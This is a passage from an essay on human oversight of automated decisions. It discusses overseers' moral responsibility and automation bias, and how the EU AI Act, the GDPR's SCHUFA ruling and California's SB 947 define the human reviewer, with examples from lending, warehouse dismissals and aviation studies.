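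Fischer quotes a pair of cases by the philosopher Alison McIntyre in which a forest ranger is too lazy to light a backfire, a small fire that would stop a large one by burning the trees in its path. In the original case, the ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet, so trying would have been useless. In the variant, the equipment works, but a neurologist hired by fanatics would have stopped the ranger from deciding to use it. The ranger could not have stopped the fire in either case, yet seems responsible for it only in the variant. McIntyre's explanation is that in the variant, the ranger would have succeeded if they had decided to act and tried. Randolph Clarke proposes a similar requirement for responsibility for omissions in general.

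For an overseer, this means asking whether an attempt to override the output would have worked. No action would have saved the drone in Faas and colleagues' last video, so none of those overseers was responsible for that crash, regardless of how many buttons they had. But the Tempe driver would probably have prevented the collision if she had been watching and had braked.

Even when an override would have failed, whether the overseer is at fault depends partly on what he believed. A loan officer who thinks he could help a rejected applicant by clicking "approve" and does not bother has done something wrong, even if head office would have refused her anyway. If he knows that head office would refuse her, clicking "approve" would achieve nothing, but he may still be at fault for never telling anyone that the software is turning down good applicants.

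### Responsibility that starts with accepting the job

Someone who lacked control at the crucial moment may have had it earlier. Fischer and Tognazzini give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are impaired. Even if he could not have avoided her by then, he is responsible for hitting her, because he chose to get drunk. Philosophers use the term *tracing* for holding someone responsible on the basis of an earlier choice. It applies only if the person controlled that choice and could reasonably have been expected to foresee its likely results.

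Vargas (2005) argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* that many apparently good cases fail the second requirement. One of his examples is Jeff, who deliberately becomes a jerk at 15 to attract girls and, as a middle-aged manager, lays off employees in a despicable way without giving it a thought. At 15, Jeff could not have foreseen that he would one day lay anyone off. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it is enough that he could have expected becoming a jerk to lead him to treat *some* people badly.

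Their reply makes tracing easy to apply to overseers, perhaps too easy. A loan officer who takes a job signing off on files he won't have time to read can foresee that he will refuse some people unfairly, even if he can't foresee which people. If that general foresight is enough, he could be responsible for refusals he had no power to prevent.

However, an employee may not know what the job will involve when he accepts it. If the bank advertised for someone to assess applicants, and only later brought in the software and raised the daily quota to forty files, he could not have foreseen the refusals when he signed. Leaving a job is usually harder than turning one down, and if he could not have paid his rent without this one, his decision to stay was not free enough to make him responsible either. Tracing his responsibility to that decision also fails if he stayed because his manager had promised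 to fix the problem and he had good reason to believe the promise.

Even an employee with other offers differs from Dan in another way, because getting drunk before driving is reckless and accepting an office job is not. Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* reports an argument by Matt King that recklessness or negligence can fully explain why people in tracing cases are responsible. Flummer defends tracing against King, but King's point is still a reason to ask what was wrong with taking the job before blaming the officer for it. If he meant to read what he could and report what he could not, he may have done nothing wrong by taking it.

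Tracing works much better for the managers who set the quota. They chose it without time pressure, could foresee that nobody would read forty files before lunch, and could have chosen a lower one. Tracing also works for the Tempe driver. If she looked up too late to stop, her responsibility traces back to when she started the television show.

### Moral skill and the room to use it

A bank officer with only one button to press still has the capacity for moral agency. He could immediately start exercising it at work again if the bank gave him a second button and time to think.

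The philosopher Shannon Vallor describes a slower and more serious loss in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argues that moral judgement is partly a skill, which people acquire, like a craft, by practising it repeatedly in real situations. If machines take over those situations, the skill may decay, or new staff may never develop it. An officer who has spent ten years clicking through recommendations might no longer notice what is unusual about the baker's file, in which case giving him a second button would not be enough.

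Vallor reasons philosophically from how people acquire virtues. Moral skill may last better than a craft skill because people also practise it at home, with friends and with colleagues. Still, the evidence on other skills makes it reasonable to worry that people could lose moral skill. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) review research on professional deskilling and argue that staff who have fewer chances to weigh evidence and detect errors may also lose confidence in their ability to judge without the system. Others could mistake that loss of confidence for a loss of moral skill, though encouragement and feedback might restore confidence much faster than skill.

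If moral skill does decay, workers would have more of an excuse with every year in the job, because someone who can no longer recognise a reason to make an exception fails Fischer's test and has a better excuse than someone who recognises the reason and ignores it. The employer would become more responsible over the same period, because it chose a process that left its staff less able to do what it says they are there for.

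### When deferring is the responsible choice

An overseer with time, knowledge and a working override can still let the system decide. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of this. In *weak* automation bias, a person follows the system without looking at evidence against it, which is a form of negligence. In *strong* automation bias, the person looks at the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The researchers call this epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

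They illustrate it with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without an AI. In 67 of 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. Switching improved 29 of these estimates and worsened 38 that had been correct.

One of Jovchevski and colleagues' two objections to strong automation bias is that it interferes with the person's autonomy. They imagine a radiologist who sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a heavy smoker and is confident that it needs investigating, but discharges the patient because the system has labelled the nodule benign. He acts against his own judgement, so in an important sense he is not governing himself. They concede that this argument does not cover someone who is unsure and sincerely trusts the system more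 than their own judgement. But they argue that if such a person keeps abandoning correct judgements for wrong outputs without ever trusting the system less, they may not be properly exercising the ability to revise their beliefs. They also blame working conditions, since staff who must justify every disagreement with the system may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

Jovchevski and colleagues' other objection concerns the people affected by the decision. Organisations keep a person in a life-and-death decision so that someone will consider the reasons for and against it in that particular case. An overseer who says "there was evidence against the output, but the system is usually reliable" has replaced those reasons with a reason for trusting the system. They think this reason alone is not enough to justify the decision when so much is at stake. They consider a mistake made this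 way more troubling than the same mistake by an unsupervised system.

One reply is that a responsible person defers to whichever judgement is more likely to be right. Suppose an officer and his software disagree about 100 applicants, and the software turns out to be right about 70 of them. If he always follows his own judgement, he makes 70 mistakes instead of 30, and the applicants suffer the consequences. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on tasks they cannot check, and that human intervention may then be undesirable. The dairy operator whose memory contradicted a sensor was right to believe the sensor. He could consistently believe both that he remembered milk in the container and that his memory was probably wrong.

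However, the reply depends on the system being more reliable than the person in the kind of case at hand. A system can be better than a person overall but worse when they disagree, as the AI in Rosbach's experiment was in the disagreements where the experts gave way. It can also be worse for a recognisable group. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he is not confident. The software rates her as high-risk, and he knows that its data contain too few people with incomes like hers. He follows it because it has usually been right. They say we could call his decision biased if it proves wrong. It would be just as biased if she later defaulted, because he ignored a good reason to distrust this score.

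Deference is also easier to defend on questions of fact than on questions about what to do. An officer can sensibly rely on software that has a record of correctly predicting who will repay. But suppose the baker has missed payments because of a flood, and the bank must decide whether to give her another chance. Accurate predictions don't show that the software is good at deciding what the bank owes its customers. An officer who defers to it on that question isn't making a judgement that his job requires.

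### Who answers if the overseer does not

If an overseer has an excuse, it may seem that nobody is responsible. In a 2004 paper, Andreas Matthias argued that this can happen with "learning automata", machines whose behaviour changes with experience. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* summarises his argument that the users, designers and owners of such a machine are blameless when it causes harm, because they have only limited control over it and cannot easily predict what it will do. On his view, blaming the machine also makes little sense, so there is a *responsibility gap*.

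Robert Sparrow raised a similar concern about autonomous weapons in 2007. *Instrumental Robots* illustrates the problem with a weapon that does something we would consider a war crime if a human had done it. It seems that someone ought to be responsible, and that nobody is. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, warn that AI may stop people from attributing responsibility to anyone, or may lead them to hold individuals unfairly responsible for things they could not control. An organisation that names an overseer can avoid the appearance of a responsibility gap but create a moral crumple zone.

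The gap argument best fits cases where nobody could have foreseen the harm or tested the machine better. It does not fit the cases in earlier sections well. Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay in braking, and managers reportedly chose the targets for the insurance case managers. The unpredictable behaviour of a learning machine does not explain either decision. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects the gap altogether and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, which is closer to the truth in organisations like these. Even when the overseer has an excuse, people higher up in the organisation may still be responsible.

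Others treat the gap as a problem for designers to prevent. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt the idea of guidance control from persons to whole systems, including the people who run them. They set two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control:

- *Tracking.* The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
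- *Tracing.* It must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

Tracing here requires a person who properly understands both what the system can do and their own moral position, so a name on a form is not enough. It also differs from tracing Dan's responsibility back to his drinking, because it involves a chain of people as well as a sequence of one person's choices.

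Adding a reviewer may achieve little if the system fails the tracking condition. The Uber car failed it because its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and having a driver in the car did not change that. The loan software fails it if the bank wants to lend to creditworthy people but the software has learned to refuse them.

A system could still meet both conditions when its overseer had no control. If the software responded well to the bank's moral reasons, and a senior manager understood it and answered for it, there would be meaningful human control even if the loan officer had only one button. This is a sensible result for society, which mainly needs somebody to be in control. But it means an organisation cannot use the presence of meaningful human control somewhere in the system as proof that the person who signed the letter deserves the blame.

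Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think the debate overestimates how well people understand and control their own actions. They call the control and knowledge conditions a "red herring" because cognitive science shows that people have very similar difficulties without automated systems, yet we still hold one another responsible. An experienced loan officer who refuses the baker without using any software may understand how he reached that decision no better than he understands how the software reaches one.

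The two philosophers think the distinctive problem with AI is a "vulnerability gap". Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, which describes a research project they supervise, presents this as an imbalance in dealings between AI and the people it affects. The idea is that responsibility is a practice between people who can hurt one another and answer to one another. A refused applicant can make a loan officer ashamed, and he may then decide more carefully next time, but she can't make a scoring model ashamed.

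Vallor and Vierkant's point weakens the part of this section's opening argument that relies on lack of knowledge. If people can be responsible for decisions whose workings they do not understand, an opaque recommendation is not a complete excuse. The point does much less to weaken the part about lack of power. However poorly people understand their own minds, an officer who can approve a loan is in a very different position from one who cannot, and an applicant who shames the officer who cannot will not get a better decision next time.

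### When feeling less responsible is a fault

People don't deserve blame for feeling less responsible when they really do have less control. They are at fault when the feeling is wrong and they could easily have found that out. For example, an officer who never opens the files, and so never learns how often he could have helped, is at fault for his comfortable belief that he makes no difference.

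People who rightly feel that they don't control a decision can still be at fault if they extend that feeling to things they do control. An officer with a single button is not responsible for the refusal, but he may still be able to tell the baker how to appeal, or warn his manager that the software seems to be wrong about the baker's part of town. If he does neither because "it isn't my decision", he is wrongly using his lack of control over the refusal to excuse those failures too.

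The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort the driver by telling him he was not to blame, but we would think less of him if he were as untroubled as a bystander. Someone who has sent a hundred unfair refusals under their own name might reasonably feel a similar regret, and want to put things right, without believing that they did wrong. An employer should not mistake this regret for an admission of guilt.

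Wanting to feel less responsible is harder to excuse, because people can act on that wish while they still have full control. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable for predicting behavior but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. A judge who consults a score she distrusts so that she can share the blame is still in control. She is protecting herself at the possible expense of the person she is sentencing, and she is responsible for that choice even if the score later makes her feel that the decision was not entirely hers.

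## What European and Californian law ask of the human reviewer

Legislators in Europe and California let organisations act on many automated outputs only if a person takes part, so they have had to decide what that person must be able to do. An invented case helps to compare three of their laws. A warehouse company's software counts the items each worker scans per hour and recommends dismissing a packer whose rate has been below target for six weeks. His supervisor had moved him to an aisle of heavy goods, where nobody can work as fast, but the software has no data on weight. A manager who does not know about the move looks at a graph of his scans, sees that they are low and clicks "confirm". Her check might reveal an arithmetic mistake, but it can't reveal that the heavy goods slowed him down, because the graph and the recommendation come from the same data.

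### The AI Act: equipping the overseer

Suppose first that the warehouse is in Germany. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", the organisations that use them. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, include systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine in this category, so the loan officer's software would count. The Act also lists employment as a high-risk field.

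Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things the overseer must be able to do.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the warehouse manager |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the software ignores the weight of goods |
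| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept such recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "slow" means slow for that aisle or for the whole warehouse |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can keep the packer on |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt further recommendations if she finds a fault |

This list covers both control and knowledge, so it is much better than merely requiring someone to click a button. But providers have to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a manager can have all five without using any of them.

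The item on automation bias is the weakest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the provider's duty under the Act as enabling awareness of the bias. Knowing about a bias does not remove it. The manager's workload and her employer's expectations may influence her more than a warning on the screen, and the software company does not control either of them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (here, employers) must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It would be hard to claim that a reviewer has authority if she risks dismissal for disagreeing with the system, as naviHealth's case managers reportedly did. The article does not mention time for review, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A lawyer could argue that a loan officer with forty files to clear before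 lunch lacks "the necessary support", but the text sets no limit on his workload.

Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Neither article applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The regulation attributes the delay partly to technical standards being late. It also weakened a duty that was already in force. Providers and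 deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

A system already on the market or in use before the relevant date will have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private warehouse that installs its software in 2026 and never significantly changes the design might never have to meet Articles 14 and 26.

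If the articles did apply, it is unclear whether anyone in the example would have broken them. The provider would struggle to show that it had complied if it had never explained that the software ignores weight, as would the employer if the manager had no authority to keep the packer on. But if the manager had the explanation, training and authority, and confirmed the dismissal after a glance at the graph, neither article clearly makes the dismissal unlawful, because they describe the conditions for a good review but do not require one for each decision.

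### The GDPR: when a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies now, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This right has several exceptions, and under some of them people can ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

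Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation might avoid it by having someone approve every output. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes two European bodies that have tried to prevent this. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of data protection regulators, advised that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote that Article 22 can still cover a decision that a human has merely "rubber-stamped". Both expect reviewers to weigh all the relevant information, but the warehouse manager looked only at the scans.

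The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay credit. A bank had rejected a consumer's credit application because of his score, and he wanted to know the logic behind the score and have his data erased, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA had calculated the score but the bank had rejected the application, so the court had to decide which of them had made the decision.

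The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court reasoned that companies could get around Article 22 if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The law firm TLT explains that SCHUFA would then not have had to tell the applicant how it calculated the score, and the bank could not have told him because it did not know.

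Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. TLT considers it unclear whether one of the exceptions covers SCHUFA. A commentary on Mondaq notes that the meaning of "draws strongly" is also unsettled.

The judgment gives some legal support to a loan officer who says that the score determined the outcome. The court looked at how closely refusals followed low scores, which is similar to what Douer and Meyer's formula for causal responsibility measures. It gave little weight to who formally refused the loan, but it did not rule on whether any bank employee was to blame.

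How often people follow a score is also a rough guide to how carefully they review it. The dairy operators were right to obey every alert because the sensors were reliable. A bank's staff might likewise follow nearly all low scores after examining each file and finding the scores sound. To distinguish that bank from one where staff never open the files, a court would need evidence of what the staff looked at and whether they ever found a reason to disagree.

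The warehouse packer could argue that the manager's click was a token gesture and that the software alone had dismissed him. His case would be stronger if managers confirmed almost every recommendation. If an outside firm supplied the productivity scores, he could also use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that this firm had made the decision. The judgment concerned credit scores, so applying its reasoning to productivity scores is an inference, though its wording about ending a contract would fit a dismissal.

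### California: checking an output against its own data

If the warehouse were in California, it would come under SB 947, a law on automated decision systems at work that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, calls it the No Robo Bosses Act, and his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as the first such law in the United States.

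Under the final text of California's SB 947, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies on one *primarily* must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The law defines neither "primarily" nor "corroborate", but it allows the human to use data "collected or used to produce" the system's output, "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". This other information can include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews.

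The word "or" means the warehouse manager may have done enough. She used the scan records, which the software had also used to produce its output. A court could still decide that rereading them corroborates nothing, since "corroborate" usually implies support from another source, but the text makes that harder to argue. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". Under that wording, she would probably have had to find out where the packer was working.

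The law is stronger when the reviewer does find a problem. If she concludes that the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision. A manager who knew about the heavy goods could therefore block the recommendation, at least on paper. The law also forbids employers to retaliate against employees for using their rights under it, complaining, or helping to enforce it. It doesn't expressly protect a reviewer who refuses to corroborate an output. She could argue that refusing helps to enforce the law, but she might not want to risk her job when a court could disagree.

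When the employer tells the packer he has lost his job, it must also give him a written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name someone he can contact. He can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data. Successive versions of the bill on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators reduced these rights. An earlier version would have let workers get a copy of their last 12 months of data and sue the employer themselves. Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final law, and the penalty is $500 per violation.

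Employers can also argue that the law's main duties do not apply because they did not rely primarily on the software. Once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that claim or that it complied. However, the opening words of the provision that sets this burden of proof refer to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently left over from drafts that also covered deactivating workers' accounts, and do not mention termination, so an employer might argue that the burden does not shift when it has fired someone.

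### Green's objection: the reviewer makes the system look safe

In a 2021 paper, Ben Green challenges the assumption behind all these laws that a person can catch the system's errors. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

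Green argues first that most research shows people cannot do what these policies expect. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people who would have been released based on their scores, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Letting people override a system can therefore add new errors without removing the old ones. He acknowledges the Allegheny screeners as a counterexample.

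Green also writes that automation can weaken operators' sense of control, responsibility and moral agency, citing Cummings and the autopilot study. Neither source fully supports this claim, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since reviewers who feel fully responsible can still miss errors.

His second argument is that requiring oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. Allegheny County's human services department defended its screening tool by saying that supervisors had "full discretion" over the decisions. Courts in Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. In each case, the agency or court answered doubts about the algorithm by pointing to human discretion, and nobody had to show that the humans corrected the algorithm's mistakes. If something then goes wrong, the agency and the company that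 sold the software can blame the employee who approved the output, which puts that employee in a moral crumple zone.

Green proposes that agencies justify both the algorithm and its human oversight before using them. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also have to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

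This proposal puts the burden on the people with the most control. In the warehouse, it would mean asking whether scans per hour are a fair measure of work before asking whether the manager looked at the graph properly. But the proposal is for government agencies, and it is hard to see who would hold a public vote on a private company's software. It could also keep a bad human process in place while an agency gathers evidence for a better one. The AI Act takes a small step in this direction by barring public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. The public can then find out that the system exists, but registration gives them no power to reject it.

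### The reply: somewhere to direct a challenge

Defenders of these laws can reply that a duty of review helps the people affected even when the reviewer catches few errors, because it gives them something specific to challenge. The packer can ask who reviewed his dismissal, what she looked at and whether she could have decided otherwise, and he might learn that nobody considered the heavy goods. Without such a duty, the warehouse could tell him only that its software is accurate on average.

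To challenge his dismissal, the packer has to know that an automated system was involved. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. California's rule covers fewer cases because it requires notice only from employers who relied primarily on a system. The employer gives that notice at dismissal, when the packer has already lost his wages, and gives none if it decides that it did not rely primarily on the software. Green similarly criticizes the right to ask for human intervention because it helps only people who have the knowledge and means to use it after the harm has happened.

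The SCHUFA case shows that an individual's challenge can succeed. It counts against Green's view, published two years before the judgment, that rules on "solely" automated decisions offer only flimsy protection. However, the court protected the applicant by looking past the bank's formal decision to the score behind it. The bank's involvement in the refusal had not protected him, so the case also supports Green's doubts about nominal reviewers.

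His concern about blame also needs qualifying, because these rules don't make the reviewer legally liable for a poor review. The AI Act's oversight duties fall on providers and deployers, and California's penalties fall on employers. An employer could still discipline her, and the packer may blame her because she is the person he can see. The reply works best if a challenge also leads to scrutiny of the employer's choice of measure, staffing and records. Green's proposal is also compatible with a right of review, since the proposal applies before an organisation adopts a system and the right applies after a decision.

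### Why compliance is hard to test

An organisation's claim that its oversight is effective is worth little unless someone can check it. Langer and colleagues contrast two ways to do this. An auditor could use a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has received training, knows that people tend to overtrust AI and has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

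Checklists are easy to use, but an organisation can pass one even if its overseers catch no errors. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could override the system, which would have satisfied an auditor's checklist, yet they accepted many wrong recommendations. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, some organisations offer even less evidence, presenting an organisational chart as proof that they have met Article 26.

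Testing people's performance gives better evidence but takes far more work. Suppose an auditor plants five faulty recommendations among the manager's cases. If she notices only half of all faults, she has about a 19% chance of catching at least four of the five. With 20 planted faults, her chance of catching at least 16 falls to 0.6%, but someone has to prepare 20 believable faults. The auditor must also include sound recommendations, because a manager who rejected everything would catch every fault. The organisation might have to repeat the test whenever the software or the staff changed, and good results in a warehouse would be weak evidence of how reviewers perform in a hospital.

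Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing performance when the results are unclear. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would have with the physicians. For decisions as serious as dismissal, also testing a sample of organisations whose paperwork looks perfect would be safer.

The lack of agreed standards makes both methods harder. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best option available. Small businesses may not know whether they are complying. Standards bodies are still working on this, but some of what the law is meant to protect has no agreed measure. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. An auditor can plant a broken scanner and count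 how often the manager notices it, but has no established right answer to use when checking the manager's decision on whether a slow packer deserved another month.

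## Designing an oversight role that a person can carry out

An auditor who finds that a reviewer misses most faults still has to work out what to change about the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to do this in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer can do so only if four conditions hold.

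| Condition | What the overseer needs | How its absence might show at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would change the outcome | Head office reverses the loan officer's approvals |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to tell when to act, and how | He sees only the score and the figures behind it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | By the thirtieth file he no longer takes in what he reads |
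| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent harm | He earns a bonus for clearing files quickly |

On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also wants to do the job well. A bank that says its officers make the loan software safe is therefore claiming that they have power, knowledge and self-control. If they lack these, the bank can't rely on them for safety or fairly blame them for the software's mistakes.

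This account of self-control may be too strict as a theory of blame. Frankfurt's Jones would lack self-control by this standard because he could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems responsible for what he did. For designing a job, though, the strict standard is the right one, because an overseer who cannot change anything protects nobody, even if he deserves blame.

### Power to change the outcome

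Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. An unattractive option can still be real. A worker who can stop a whole production line has causal power, even if stopping it for no reason would be foolish. An override available only for a split second may give the overseer no causal power.

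Asking overseers whether they feel in control will not reliably expose a pseudo-option, because people in the drone study felt about as responsible with two useless buttons as with six. The bank could check a sample of the officer's overrides against the letters that applicants received. It needs to investigate any case in which he clicked "approve" but the applicant got a refusal.

The officer also needs options besides "approve" and "refuse". When a file is incomplete, he would have to guess between those two, so he should be able to ask for more information or pass the file to a colleague with more time.

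A person can work from a short list of options if the correct one is on it. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with at least a chosen probability, say 95%, of containing the correct one. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from all the possible answers. They can also reserve their attention for cases that the system hasn't narrowed to one answer. But at 95%, as many as one set in twenty could lack the correct answer, and the system might act on some of those sets without human review.

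### Time to find the mistakes

Suppose the bank moves the loan officer to a central office, where he reviews 240 of the software's decisions in an eight-hour shift. Even without breaks, he has two minutes for each. A proper check takes 12 minutes, because he has to read the accounts and sometimes telephone the applicant, so he can properly check only 40 a shift.

If 3% of the decisions are wrong, a shift of 240 decisions contains 7.2 mistakes on average, and a random sample of 40 contains 1.2. Even if the reviewer catches every mistake in the 40 files he checks, an average of six wrong decisions a day still reach applicants. On about three shifts in ten, his 40 files contain no mistakes.

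He could instead spend two minutes on every case, but he would find more mistakes only if he caught more than one in six of them at that speed. In two minutes he might notice a missing page, but he probably wouldn't discover that the baker's takings fell last year because the road outside her shop was closed.

To check everything properly, the bank would need six officers on each shift. It could also use a filter to choose which cases a single officer sees. Sterz and colleagues list such filters among the aids to epistemic access. If the filter chose 40 cases that contained half the mistakes, the officer could catch 3.6 mistakes a day, three times as many as with a random selection. The other 200 decisions would go out with no human check, and the bank should say so rather than put the officer's name on those letters.

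Jovchevski and colleagues say that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload do not always count as automation bias. They apply this to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used during the Gaza war to list potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved some targets after a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts could not reasonably have verified a target in that time, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. By the same reasoning, if an unreasonable workload causes a bank officer to miss six mistakes a day, sending the officer on a course about bias does not address the cause.

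### Warnings, instructions and questions

An overseer with enough time still has to know what to look for. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an attempt to teach this. In the experiment, 144 students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. On average, they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events.

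| Remedy | Effect on following wrong instructions | Effect on missing unannounced events |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a second crew member | None found | None found |
| Showing the word "Verify" with every instruction | None found | None found |
| Telling people they must verify every instruction | No significant fall (3.31, against 3.84 with ordinary training) | None found |
| Explaining both kinds of error and how to avoid them | Fell to 2.59 | None found |

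Explaining the errors was the only remedy that worked. Students who received the explanation followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, which gives some experimental support to the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. But these students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

Skitka gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to represent the other work a co-pilot does. The second crew member's failure is therefore good evidence against counting a busy colleague as an extra safeguard, but it does not show that a second reader with nothing else to do would be useless.

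*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in hiring. Participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. The researchers gave some participants only general information about the system, told others that it could make errors, and told the rest that they were responsible for the decision. Participants warned about errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly than those given only general information. To the researchers' surprise, those told they were responsible did not. A likely reason is that a warning about errors, unlike a reminder of responsibility, gives people something to look for.

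People who checked more also selected more suitable applicants. This is only a correlation, and conscientious people may be better at both checking and selecting. Kupfer and colleagues also recommend showing decision makers data that is less condensed. A single suitability score leaves little to check, and participants with highly condensed data spent less time on the screen that displayed it.

More recent proposals try to make people think before they accept an output. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider the reasons for a decision, and "defeaters", which give them grounds to doubt the system. A defeater for the loan officer might be a note that the software has seen few applicants with seasonal incomes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes similar "reasoning probes" for important decisions,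 such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

Such prompts are more specific than "Verify" and require an answer, so they may work where it failed, but the case for them is still mostly theoretical. A related technique, having people make their own judgment before they see the advice, did not protect the physicians in the heart-sound trial, although Sterz and colleagues cite earlier research in which it partly reduced the influence of the system's answer.

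Answering the prompts also takes time. If the officer spent 30 seconds answering a question about each of his 240 cases, he would lose two hours of a shift that is already too short, and he would soon start pasting in the same answer each time. The bank should save such questions for a few cases where a mistake would be serious or the software has a known weakness.

### Staying attentive

In another experiment, Skitka measured how an automated monitor affects attention by having 80 students do the same kind of flight task with or without one. On average, students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18.

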